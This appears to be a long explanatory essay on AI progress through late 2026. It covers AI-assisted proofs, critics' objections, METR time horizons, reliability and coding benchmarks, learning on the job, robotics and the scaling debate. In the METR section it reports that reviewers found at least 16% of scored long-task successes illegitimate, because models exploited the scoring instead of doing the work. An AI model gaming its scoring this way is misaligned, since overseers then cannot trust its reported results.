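A critic can accept all these proofs and still object that the models only recombined known methods, as they did in some of the October results. The mathematician Roman Sauer has a favourite trick, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a distant field. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he writes that the trick turned up in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He was stunned, and called the solutions "deeply creative". He also repeats a common saying among mathematicians, that each of them has only a few tricks and applies them repeatedly. A definition of a new idea that excludes reusing a trick in an unexpected place would also exclude most published mathematics.

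There is also evidence that AI can do more than reuse known ideas. In August 2026 Anthropic asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it proved that a larger share of the zeros lie on the critical line than had been proved before. James Maynard, of the University of Oxford, told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea, which this new result seems to provide". Maynard had no stake in Claude's success, so his opinion is worth more than the company's. Anthropic called the result an unintended by-product, so it perhaps fits the sceptic's 2025 prediction that AI would make breakthroughs only by accident, but the three proofs do not, because they came from attempts to solve those very problems.

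It is too early to say how much of the Riemann proof is new. Tao said in March that mathematicians prize the problem partly because they are fairly sure a solution needs a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Alpöge describes such a connection, but few people can yet follow it. Rubinstein is writing a guide for human readers, but the 265-page draft of 22 November still rests on thirteen statements that it does not prove. The length of the original proof is no sign of depth. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts a written version at 60,000 pages, and Alpöge bets that most of it is unnecessary. By 25 November there was a version with 76,000 lines of code, less than half a per cent of the original.

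Mathematicians also want to understand why a theorem is true, and a proof that nobody can read doesn't help much. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects people to find many uses for the "clever new ideas" in the October papers once they understand them. These are reasons to do more work on explaining the proofs, but not to doubt that the problems are solved.

### Marcus's reply

The day after OpenAI's October release, Marcus (2026) complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that the company had disclosed almost nothing about its method. Readers did not know how OpenAI had designed or trained the system, how often it failed, or whether it wrote each proof in one go or went back and forth with Lean. He wrote that the system could be "a legitimate step toward AGI" or a clever use of Lean and artificial training data that would be no use outside mathematics.

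Two days after the Riemann proof, Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, called the news "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that Claude could not have done it alone. An exceptionally talented mathematician had guided it for months, and Marcus said AGI would not have needed that guidance. He had not heard of any new technique in the proof. He also stressed that it depended heavily on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formalised mathematics built by hundreds of people or more. Medicine and business have nothing like mathlib, he argued, so success where a computer can check the answer may not carry over to them. He compared the proof to the computer Deep Blue beating Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, an amazing feat that led to little outside chess.

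In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) accuses sceptics of a "neverending shell game", in which they promise to reconsider if AI does a particular thing, then name another once it has. The accusation is unfair to Marcus's argument about checking. He predicted in 2024 that methods that rely on verifiable answers would help mathematics more than other fields, and so far they have.

| Marcus's point | Riemann hypothesis | Navier–Stokes | Invariant subspace |
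|---|---|---|---|
| An expert's guidance was essential | True of the opening strategy | Disputed | Not on the published account |
| The company did not disclose its methods | Partly true: Alpöge described the work, but the model was internal | Partly true: OpenAI gave the scale of the run, but the model was internal | Partly true: the argument is public, but the model was internal |
| A computer could check the answer | True | True | True |

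Alpöge's own account of the Riemann proof supports Marcus on guidance. Alpöge chose the problem and the opening strategy, which few people could have done. But his timeline, from 6 October to 16 November, is shorter than Marcus implies. It begins with one of OpenAI's October results, so AI had supplied some of the material he started from. In the blog post *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the mathematician Persiflage (2026) wonders how much of Alpöge's success reflects skill with AI and how much reflects access to better models and more computing power, and guesses that it reflects some of both.

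Not every result needed this kind of guidance. In the August work on the zeta function, people mostly offered encouragement, such as telling Claude to "believe in itself", according to TechSpot. OpenAI said that a single agent with a single prompt produced almost all of the October results, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) mentions a 16-year-old who solved combinatorial conjectures with an AI pipeline on her laptop. The conjectures were much smaller problems than the Riemann hypothesis, but she did not have Alpöge's expertise.

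Frank (2026), in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, points out that people gave the AI both the problems and the history of earlier work on them. Human mathematicians depend on earlier work just as much, so this doesn't distinguish them from AI. The point about the problems is stronger, because mathematicians decided over many decades which questions were worth asking, and solving those questions doesn't show that AI can pose good ones.

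Marcus's complaint about disclosure matters for judging how far the model's ability extends, because people need to know how often it fails and what help it had. Anyone can check a finished proof without that information. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to its model, so the 372 results amount to roughly 9%, well below the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. OpenAI released its prompts for only ten of the problems. Marcus was right that a list of successes is a poor guide to what the model can do, though solving even 9% of problems that specialists had failed to solve is remarkable.

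### Physics and biology

Marcus's point about checking is the hardest to answer because it applies to all three proofs. Developers can use a checker in training to reward right answers, and a model can use one as it works to reject a false step before building on it. Without Lean, nobody would have had any reason to believe the Riemann proof, which runs to millions of lines.

The comparison with Deep Blue is weaker, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude and OpenAI's models are general language models. In *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), Chandra and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert up to about a day. Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of less than $3 each. Several of its answers looked wrong until the researchers found mistakes in the human solutions. Astra also learned the ARC-AGI-3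 games and read the 1809 cipher. Its abilities therefore extend well beyond formal proof, though the physics problems were well defined and had definite final answers.

A case from biology is more doubtful. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents, searching DNA databases for 21 hours, had found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes. CNN's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, but thought people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic had told *The New York Times* in September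 that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot see them.

As of early October, nobody knew what the enzymes do. This is common in biology, where finding a system takes much less time than learning its function in the laboratory, but it makes the result much weaker evidence than a proof, even if Claude had no help. VentureBeat lists another result of this kind from November, a "candidate framework" for a quantum theory of gravity. Physicists have no way to certify such a theory comparable to how volunteers could certify the Riemann proof in a day.

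### Work without a checkable answer

The three proofs show that a language model can solve a problem without having seen someone else's solution. AI can therefore do original mathematics, and it gained this ability years before most forecasters expected.

Marcus's narrower claim, that this success may not carry over to work without checkable answers, has not been refuted. Williams accepts that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. A good test in science would be for laboratories to run some experiments proposed by AI and some proposed by scientists, without knowing which were which, and compare how many succeed. This would take months or years, and it would show whether a model can judge what is promising before anyone can check its judgment.

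Marcus quotes Jeremy Kahn's remark that solving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't help anyone negotiate a contract or work out a company's tax correctly. Tax has written rules and usually a right answer, so methods that worked in mathematics might well carry over to it. But a negotiator seldom finds out whether a better deal was available, so developers training a model to negotiate would have trouble deciding which attempts to reward.

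## Long tasks, reliability and learning on the job

Most jobs have no proof checker, and they require abilities that proving theorems doesn't test. An employee has to complete work that takes days, get simple things right every time, improve with experience and, in many jobs, handle objects. Critics say that language models still lack these abilities. Models have been closing the gap on long tasks quickly since 2023, and there is a good estimate of how quickly. The best models now make few mistakes on easy questions, although the measurements go back only a few months. Robot control improved slowly until the summer of 2026 and has improved sharply since. The critics' strongest point is learning on the job, because companies have found useful workarounds but haven't clearly solved the problem.

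### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon quantifies the complaint that models lose their way in long tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the metric, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the current version.

METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and computer security. It times the people who succeed and takes the geometric mean, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt. A model then tries each task six times, and staff check the runs for cheating. METR plots the model's successes against the human times and fits an S-shaped curve. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the human times at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

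A model's time horizon measures how hard the tasks are by how long they take people. Models usually finish the same tasks several times faster. If a model has a 50% horizon of two hours, its chance of solving a particular two-hour task can still be well above or below 50%. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

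The professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they start each task without knowing the project, as a new employee or freelancer would. Someone who already knew the project would need less time. METR therefore compares models with capable newcomers, and its figures don't include what people gain by staying in a job.

### From minutes to a working week

METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January and found that the 50% horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days on the older set. Growth also seems to have sped up over that period. Using data available in August 2025, Greenblatt estimated a doubling time of about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

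METR's newest results, published on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), include much longer tasks than before. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, counting back from Astra's launch at one doubling every 131 days gives a horizon of about three minutes in March 2023, when GPT-4 came out.

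Going from three minutes to a week is slightly less impressive than it sounds. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. But GPT-5 was already well past that easier range in August 2025, and the time horizon has kept doubling since then, if anything faster.

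The speed of growth is much better established than the horizon of any one model. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with several changes to how it treats the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3, turning a 40-hour horizon into anything from 17 to 92 hours.

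The newest models are the hardest to measure because they solve nearly every task. METR can estimate the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time only if the model fails a fair number of tasks, and with January's set it considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, warned in April that the chart might soon be obsolete. Long tasks are also scarce, and METR has often had to guess how long they take people, as Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. November's longer tasks help with the shortage of tasks that models fail, but their human times are estimates too.

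Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* cites a METR review of runs that automatic scoring had counted as successes on tasks longer than eight hours. Reviewers judged at least 16% of them illegitimate because the model had exploited the scoring instead of doing the work. METR corrects for the cases it catches.

### Succeeding four times in five

Few employers would accept even odds, so the 80% horizon matters more to them. A simple model of failure gives something to compare it with. Suppose an AI system runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of human work. Its chance of finishing a task that takes a person *t* hours is then

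chance of success = e^(−risk × t)

Risk × t is ln 2, or 0.693, at the 50% horizon and ln 1.25, or 0.223, at the 80% horizon. The 80% horizon is therefore 0.32 times the 50% horizon, whatever the risk is. A system with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of 3.9 hours.

METR measured wider gaps than that. The first two rows of the table use METR figures that tdo (2025) quotes in *tdko's Shortform*, and the third uses Metavert's summary.

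| System | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Strongest models METR had assessed by October 2026 | 16 hours or more | 3 to 4 hours | 0.25 or less |
| Constant risk of failure | 12 hours | 3.9 hours | 0.32 |

The likely reason is that a model's failures depend mainly on what the task requires, rather than on chance. GPT-5 solved or failed most two-hour tasks on every attempt. If its failures were mainly due to chance, it would have solved almost every task on some attempts and failed it on others. Some fairly short tasks contain something a model can't do, which pulls the 80% horizon down, while some long tasks contain nothing it has difficulty with. On a curve as flat as GPT-5's, a model still succeeds 24% of the time on tasks four times as long as its 50% horizon. If the risk of failure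 were constant throughout a task, it would succeed only 6% of the time.

METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at about the same rate, so the 80% horizon remains about a fifth of the 50% horizon. At that ratio, models reach any given task length at 80% reliability roughly eight to ten months after they reach it at 50%. The gap would be much larger at 99%. METR doesn't estimate a 99% horizon, because it would need many more very short tasks. With a constant risk of failure, a 12-hour horizon at 50% would shrink to about ten minutes at 99%, and on METR's flatter curves it would be shorter still.

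### Messy work and judgement

METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score most of them, which usually isn't true of real work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* sets out the critics' case, including that no model at the time succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and has found that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program runs tests on it. It replies that the trend is similar in other fields, where horizons have also grown exponentially, though from very different levels.

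For the November update, METR added tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new ways of testing AI. METR's researchers scored the results and found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kelly Hong of Epoch AI tried six models on the organisation's own work and found, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), that none met the standard expected of an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index.

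Those results are the best support for Marcus's doubt that success in mathematics will carry over to work without checkable answers, but they are too new to show whether the gap has narrowed since 2023. Over shorter periods, the evidence is mixed. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, compared GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's previous model. On simulated projects lasting several weeks, with thousands of files, Astra scored about 90 points higher than its predecessor on a scale like chess ratings, roughly equivalent to winning 63% of comparisons between the two.

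Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on ordinary office tasks, scoring about 45 points lower on the firm's version of GDPval, the test of paid work that OpenAI left out of Astra's launch materials. Astra took 24 steps per task where its predecessor took 45, so it may have stopped too soon rather than lacked the skill.

### Getting easy questions right every time

Critics also point to absurd mistakes. A model that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis may still miscount the coffee mugs in a picture. *Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google, is the most careful measurement of such mistakes so far.

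Its 544 questions form 136 families, each with one question and three close variants. One question asks how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Kelly and colleagues had 18 models answer every question six times. The usual score is the share of answers that are right. The stricter score is the chance that sixteen answers, four picked at random for each question in a family, are all right.

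A single mistake sharply lowers the stricter score. Suppose a model is right on all six tries at three of the variants and on five of six at the fourth. It has answered 23 of 24 correctly, or 96%. But only 5 of the 15 ways to pick four of the six answers to the fourth variant leave out the mistake, so the family scores 33%.

The five best models scored 96 to 98% on a single try and averaged 86% on the stricter score. The table compares each company's model from around September with its successor in November.

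| Model | One try | All sixteen right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |

In both cases, the shortfall from a perfect score roughly halved within about two months. Nobody has comparable figures for 2023. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model from the first half of 2026 got wrong, so testing older models on them now would exaggerate the improvement.

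Kelly and colleagues conclude that the best models rarely lack the ability to answer, because they solve at least one question in nearly every family. But their results for GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that its few failures were mostly on questions it could not answer. It got 97.9% of the questions right at least once in four tries and 97.5% right all four times, so it was inconsistent on only 0.4%. It got 2.1% wrong every time, and trying again would not have helped. Inconsistency was a bigger problem for weaker models.

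People make mistakes on these questions too. Four people working without tools answered the first question in each family, and their individual answers were right 90.8% of the time, below the best models' scores on one try. That figure overstates human accuracy, because Kelly and colleagues had already dropped the questions that two or more of the four got wrong. They did not test whether people stay right through repeated tries and variants, so the 86% doesn't show that models are less reliable than people.

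But models and people fail at different things, which is the better argument that models lack some ability. People found the picture questions easiest and made more mistakes in logic and arithmetic, while the models showed the reverse pattern. Visual mistakes made up 73% of the models' wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. More reasoning did little to reduce them. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at length instead of briefly, its strict score rose from 55% to 98% on mathematics and step-by-step procedures, but only from 67% to 70% on pictures. In another 8% of wrong answers, the model either accepted a false premise or gave the solution to a famous puzzle without noticing a changed detail. Chollet's complaint about templates still applies to these mistakes, but they are a small share of the few that models made.

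Small error rates can matter a great deal in long tasks. A model that got each step right 97.8% of the time and could never correct a mistake would finish a thirty-step job only about half the time. Work that takes a person a week surely has far more than thirty steps, yet the best models complete such tasks about half the time, so they must be catching many of their own mistakes.

Making things up has been a more persistent problem. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 no points for avoiding it. Artificial Analysis measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have admitted not knowing. That rate fell from 92% for Astra's predecessor to 51% for Astra. This is a big improvement within one generation, but the rate is still high.

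### Code that a maintainer would accept

Reliability is also a problem in programming, where code can pass every test and still be too clumsy, or too unlike the rest of the project, for anyone to want it. The coding company Cognition built a benchmark around this problem. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue that working code is now the minimum to expect, and that code should be judged by whether the person who maintains the project would accept it.

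According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a model works alone on one reported problem in a real open-source project. Graders then apply hidden tests and a maintainer's checklist that covers whether the change works, whether it breaks anything else, and whether it follows the project's conventions.

Cognition released a second version of FrontierCode in October 2026. The next month, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 49.1% on it, the best result in the company's comparison. Models had scored 81% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, so much apparently finished work falls short when someone checks its quality. But the low score partly reflects Cognition's choice of hard problems, and the first FrontierCode came out only in June, which is too recent to show a trend since 2023.

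### Learning on the job

In his June 2025 essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who had pressed Chollet a year earlier, described spending many hours trying to get language models to help with his podcast. He found that they were passable at tasks such as tidying up transcripts but never got better. A new employee might do worse on the first day, but would learn what Patel liked, notice mistakes and improve over months. Patel thought this ability to learn was most of what makes people useful at work.

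Patel compared improving a model by rewriting its instructions to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A child normally learns by blowing, listening and adjusting. In his analogy, the teacher instead sends each student away at the first mistake and gives the next student, who has never touched a saxophone, written notes on what went wrong. Nobody would learn to play that way, however good the notes were.

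By late 2026, developers had three ways to make up for the problem. They could have the model keep notes in files, let it work with a very long record of what had happened so far, or train it further.

Notes help, but they lose information. GPT-6 Astra did much better on the ARC-AGI-3 games when it could keep its earlier reasoning as well as its notes. A fuller record also helped in a small test described in a Chinese news report, 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. Astra controlled a simulated robot that had to put blocks in a box. It succeeded in all four arrangements when it had the history of its moves, but in only two when it didn't. In both failures, it picked up the block, then kept trying to put it down in the same unsuccessful way.

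A model won't necessarily use what is in a long record. R&D World covered an experiment in which AI agents worked as researchers for six days, each with a budget of $3,000. They could read the literature, run experiments and write papers. But they kept pursuing weak ideas and had trouble using reviewers' comments, and the reviewers rejected their papers.

Of the three, further training is the closest to how a person learns, because it changes the model itself, but it is also the least developed. When Chaudhry and colleagues trained a Google model on new facts, the model could use them much less flexibly than when the same facts were in its prompt. OpenAI and Anthropic release improved models every few months, but a new model is better at programming in general and has no more information about a particular office.

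*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) directly tests learning from practice, using a procedure much like Patel's saxophone lesson. A model controls a simulated humanoid robot in ten kinds of task. It practises each one five times, in a different scene each time, and then loses everything except the files it has written. A fresh copy reads the files and tries ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and details.

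One task is to play a given melody on a toy piano, and GPT-6.2 Astra got it right in all ten scenes. One reason this is possible, which Patel's analogy misses, is that a model can leave its successor working code as well as advice, so the successor doesn't have to relearn how to press the keys. The final scores don't by themselves show how much the practice helped, since a model might have managed some tasks without it. It is also much easier to write a program that presses toy piano keys than one that captures a saxophonist's breath or an editor's sense of what Patel would like.

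Knowledge that someone can write down is therefore no longer much of an obstacle. In early 2023 a chatbot lost nearly everything at the end of a conversation, and by late 2026 a model could work for days from its own files. Skill that builds up through experience remains an obstacle. The only official scores for storing long-term memories, from Hendrycks and colleagues, were zero for both GPT-4 and GPT-5, and nobody has tracked this ability closely enough since 2023 to say how fast it is improving. A convincing test would put a model and a new employee in the same job for three months and compare how much each improved between the first week and the last. METR's comparison with newcomers can't measure that improvement.

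### Robots

Whether physical work belongs in human-level AI depends on the definition. The survey definition includes every task that workers do, while Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skill. A robot can also fail because its hand is clumsy, which is weak evidence of a flaw in the intelligence controlling it. Still, knowing how to pick something up depends partly on understanding, which critics have long said language models lack because they learned from text.

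Tests of 2025 models gave skeptics good evidence. The newsletter In the Loop reported one in which language models steered a simple wheeled robot, much like a robot vacuum cleaner, to fetch a block of butter from another room. Every model tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, scored 40% or less, while people scored nearly 100%.

In a November 2026 test by Artificial Analysis, AI models controlled a simulated robot with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Success varied sharply by task. Every model walked the robot to its goal every time without bumping a package out of place, and Astra was also perfect at adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a moving cart. But the models did badly at two chores a ten-year-old can do. In 90 attempts at loading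 a dishwasher, they got a total of five dishes into the rack, and none of them put any laundry in the washing machine.

Other tests show the same mixture of good understanding and poor handling. In the simulated contest that 华尔街见闻 describes, language models beat specialised robot software at following instructions and judging space, but all four lost to it at jobs such as opening doors and pouring. One model recognised a cooking pot but held it awkwardly, then lifted it properly once someone told it to use the handles. It could control the arms well enough but lacked practical knowledge that almost every adult has.

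*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, controlling a real two-armed robot, picked the right object 90% of the time, against 30% for conventional control software. Each attempt cost about $5, and the testers had to allow for the model's slow responses. Toropov's employer sells data and testing for AI, and the test used a single fixed set-up, so the result is better evidence that the approach can work than of how widely it works.

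Progress in robot software has been very uneven. Playground, a company that tests this software, combines many benchmarks into one index. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the leading model's relative ability on this index rose more than ninefold in the three months to November, after rising only 2.4-fold in the previous year. The index measures the odds of beating an older robot model, and the leader's win rate rose by much less than its odds. Its odds are now 104 to 1, so it wins about 99% of comparisons, up from about 92% in August.

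Playground's figure for five benchmarks it has followed since January 2025 is easier to interpret. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% over a year, then to 43% in the next three months. The two highest-ranked systems are now general language models, ahead of every system designed for robots. This counts against the idea that physical skill needs a separate kind of AI. But most tasks on real robots are still unsolved, and the robots are slow.

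Robots have done better in factory trials than at household chores, because a production line can present the same parts in the same places all day. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026), Google DeepMind reported that, in a proof of concept, a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. At that success rate, a robot that tried to pack 100 parts an hour would still fail four times an hour, and someone would have to correct the failures.

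Playground calculates that if the pace since September continues, the best system will complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark within a year, at about $12 per task. Three months is a short period to extrapolate from, especially when two new models account for most of the gain. But extrapolating from the previous year's results would have missed the recent jump.

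## How much compute, money and new method progress took

Human-level AI could arrive on time and still have proved harder than expected if developers needed more money or more new ideas than people had planned for. Critics are largely right that progress took more new ideas. By late 2024, companies could no longer rely on pretraining alone to improve their models and needed another method, though they found one just eighteen months after GPT-4 came out. The best-known forecast from before 2023 was close on spending, and researchers got much more out of each unit of computing power than it assumed.

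### The scaling view in early 2023

In pretraining, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Its loss measures how little probability it assigned to the one that actually came next. A loss of 2.0 means it typically assigned the correct one a probability of about 13.5%, because e^(−2.0) is about 0.135.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls along a smooth curve as developers use more computing power, provided they also enlarge the network and its supply of text:

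loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Ten times as much computing multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89. A loss of 2.0 would fall to 1.78, and the typical probability given to the right word would rise from 13.5% to about 17%. Two years later, researchers at DeepMind found that companies had been building networks too large for the amount of text they used. They also added a minimum loss to the formula, since text can't be predicted perfectly.

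The formula covers only prediction error, or loss. People who believed in scaling also argued that a model can't predict text really well without grasping what the text is about, so its abilities would improve as its loss fell. Epoch AI turned this into a forecasting method in 2023. The lower a model's loss, the more of its writing someone has to read to tell it from a person's. The method extrapolates the scaling law to estimate how much compute a model would need for its writing to be indistinguishable from a person's over a long passage. Epoch AI described its inputs as "illustrative and highly speculative guesses".

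### What bigger models failed to improve

In November 2024 the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointment at Google and Anthropic. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, but Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and long a leading believer in scale, told Reuters on the record that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued.

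OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, said its pretraining used roughly ten times as much compute as GPT-4's. He found it a little better at everything, in ways that were hard to point to. OpenAI charged developers 15 to 30 times as much for it as for GPT-4o. Within two months, the company announced that it would stop offering GPT-4.5 to developers because a cheaper model did as well or better on many tasks.

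This was a commercial disappointment, but it doesn't show that the scaling law had stopped holding. Under that law, using ten times as much compute lowers the loss by 11%, and lowering it by another 11% takes ten times as much again. Even if the law holds, a company that keeps scaling up will eventually find the next step too expensive for the improvement it brings.

Chollet's evidence is more damaging because it concerns the second step, from lower loss to new abilities. He estimates that developers scaled up models with only pretraining about 50,000-fold after he launched his first puzzle test, yet these models' scores on it rose only from zero to around 10%. If the 50,000 refers to computing power, Kaplan's formula implies a 42% lower loss. The probability a model typically gives the right word would rise from 13.5% to about 31%. A model could therefore get much better at predicting text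 and remain almost as bad at unfamiliar puzzles.

However, one family of puzzles can't show that pretraining had stopped helping with everything else. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, a leader of the project, credited much of its improvement to better pretraining and said he saw no limit to further gains, though he had an interest in saying so. The critics' wider case for a plateau had also weakened. In late 2024, Second Thoughts reported that they pointed to miscounted letters in "strawberry", sloppy writing and models that anyone could trick into misbehaving, but acknowledged in a footnote that their argument looked weaker after o1.

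### What the companies added

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported an experiment showing how much reinforcement learning could add to a model that was already trained. DeepSeek gave a pretrained model mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers, and rewarded it for correct answers and for following a required layout. The model was shown no worked solutions. This training raised its score on a demanding American competition for school pupils from 15.6% to 71%, with no change in the size of the network.

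By early 2026 every major general-purpose model had this kind of training, according to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. It takes a lot of computing for what the model learns. In pretraining, the model learns a little from every word of a text. In reinforcement learning, it may write hundreds of pages of reasoning and then learn only whether the final answer was right. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that a model might learn one-millionth as much per unit of computing this way as in pretraining, 80,000 Hours reports. His data were limited and came from o1 and o3, so the gap may be smaller now.

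Several AI researchers objected that efficiency was the wrong comparison. Older models almost never completed programming tasks that take a person more than about ten minutes, however long they were allowed to think, while newer ones can often do tasks that take hours. If pretraining could not have produced that ability at any affordable price, it hardly matters that models learn more from pretraining per unit of computing.

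Companies also let models use far more computing power to answer questions. By Ord's analysis, more than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models came from this extra thinking time. That was worrying because companies could afford to go from no thinking time to a minute, but not from one minute to a hundred. The world didn't have enough chips to give ordinary questions that much time, and some AI agents already cost hundreds of dollars an hour to run, about as much as a human programmer. Many analysts concluded that progress would slow in 2026.

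Time horizons, METR's measure of progress, doubled at least as fast in 2026 as before. One weakness in the argument for a slowdown, as Epoch AI had pointed out, was that it used the price of the best models at launch. The cost of reaching any given level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year, so thinking time that is unaffordable one year may be routine the next.

Tools and agent software contributed too, as the gap between Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores shows. For example, a model that can run programs doesn't have to do long calculations in words. But better software alone would not have turned older models into good agents. According to 80,000 Hours, companies also had to train models directly on tasks that require them to act independently.

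It found no major new ingredient behind the jump of early 2026. Companies seem to have combined cleaner data, more efficient reinforcement learning, better software around the models and better ways to decide which questions need long reasoning.

### New ideas or the same networks

Well before reasoning models appeared, several critics had described what they thought AI still lacked. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (March 2022), Marcus argued that scale would not make neural networks reliable and that developers needed to combine them with explicit symbols and rules. LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (June 2022) proposed systems that learn how the world works largely by observing it and plan by predicting the effects of their actions. *Second Thoughts* said in April 2023 that an AI able to do its author's job as a senior software engineer would require "a number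 of fundamental advances", each comparable to the 2017 invention of the transformer, the network design behind language models.

Sutskever reached a similar conclusion in November 2025, when he told Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research, this time with big computers. His view carries extra weight because he did so much to make scaling succeed. He also has a stake in it, because the company he now runs, Safe Superintelligence, cannot outspend Google or OpenAI and has to compete on ideas.

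The opposing view is that reasoning models are language models with more training. They use the same kind of network and still produce text one word or part of a word at a time. Most of the techniques were available by early 2023. OpenAI was already using reinforcement learning to turn models into assistants, and Google researchers had shown in January 2022 that models solve more mathematics problems when they write out the steps. *Second Thoughts* counts o1 as a new approach but says that rumours of it had long circulated under the names "Q*" and "Strawberry".

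Reinforcement learning also depends on pretraining, because it has nothing to strengthen if the model never gets a right answer. DeepSeek's model could solve some of the competition problems before reinforcement learning began because it had been pretrained on a very large scale. So it is misleading to credit the progress since 2024 to new ideas instead of scale.

Both descriptions are accurate, and comparing the systems with what each critic proposed is a better test than asking whether the methods are "new". Chollet wanted AI to search through possible programs, guided by a neural network. Reasoning models search for solutions and adapt as they answer, but mostly in ordinary language. Marcus can point to models that use symbolic tools, writing code and checking proofs in Lean, although they learned to use these tools through the kind of training he doubted. LeCun's proposal has fared worst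 so far. The leading systems of December 2026 are still language models, and they achieved the results in mathematics without the design he recommended.

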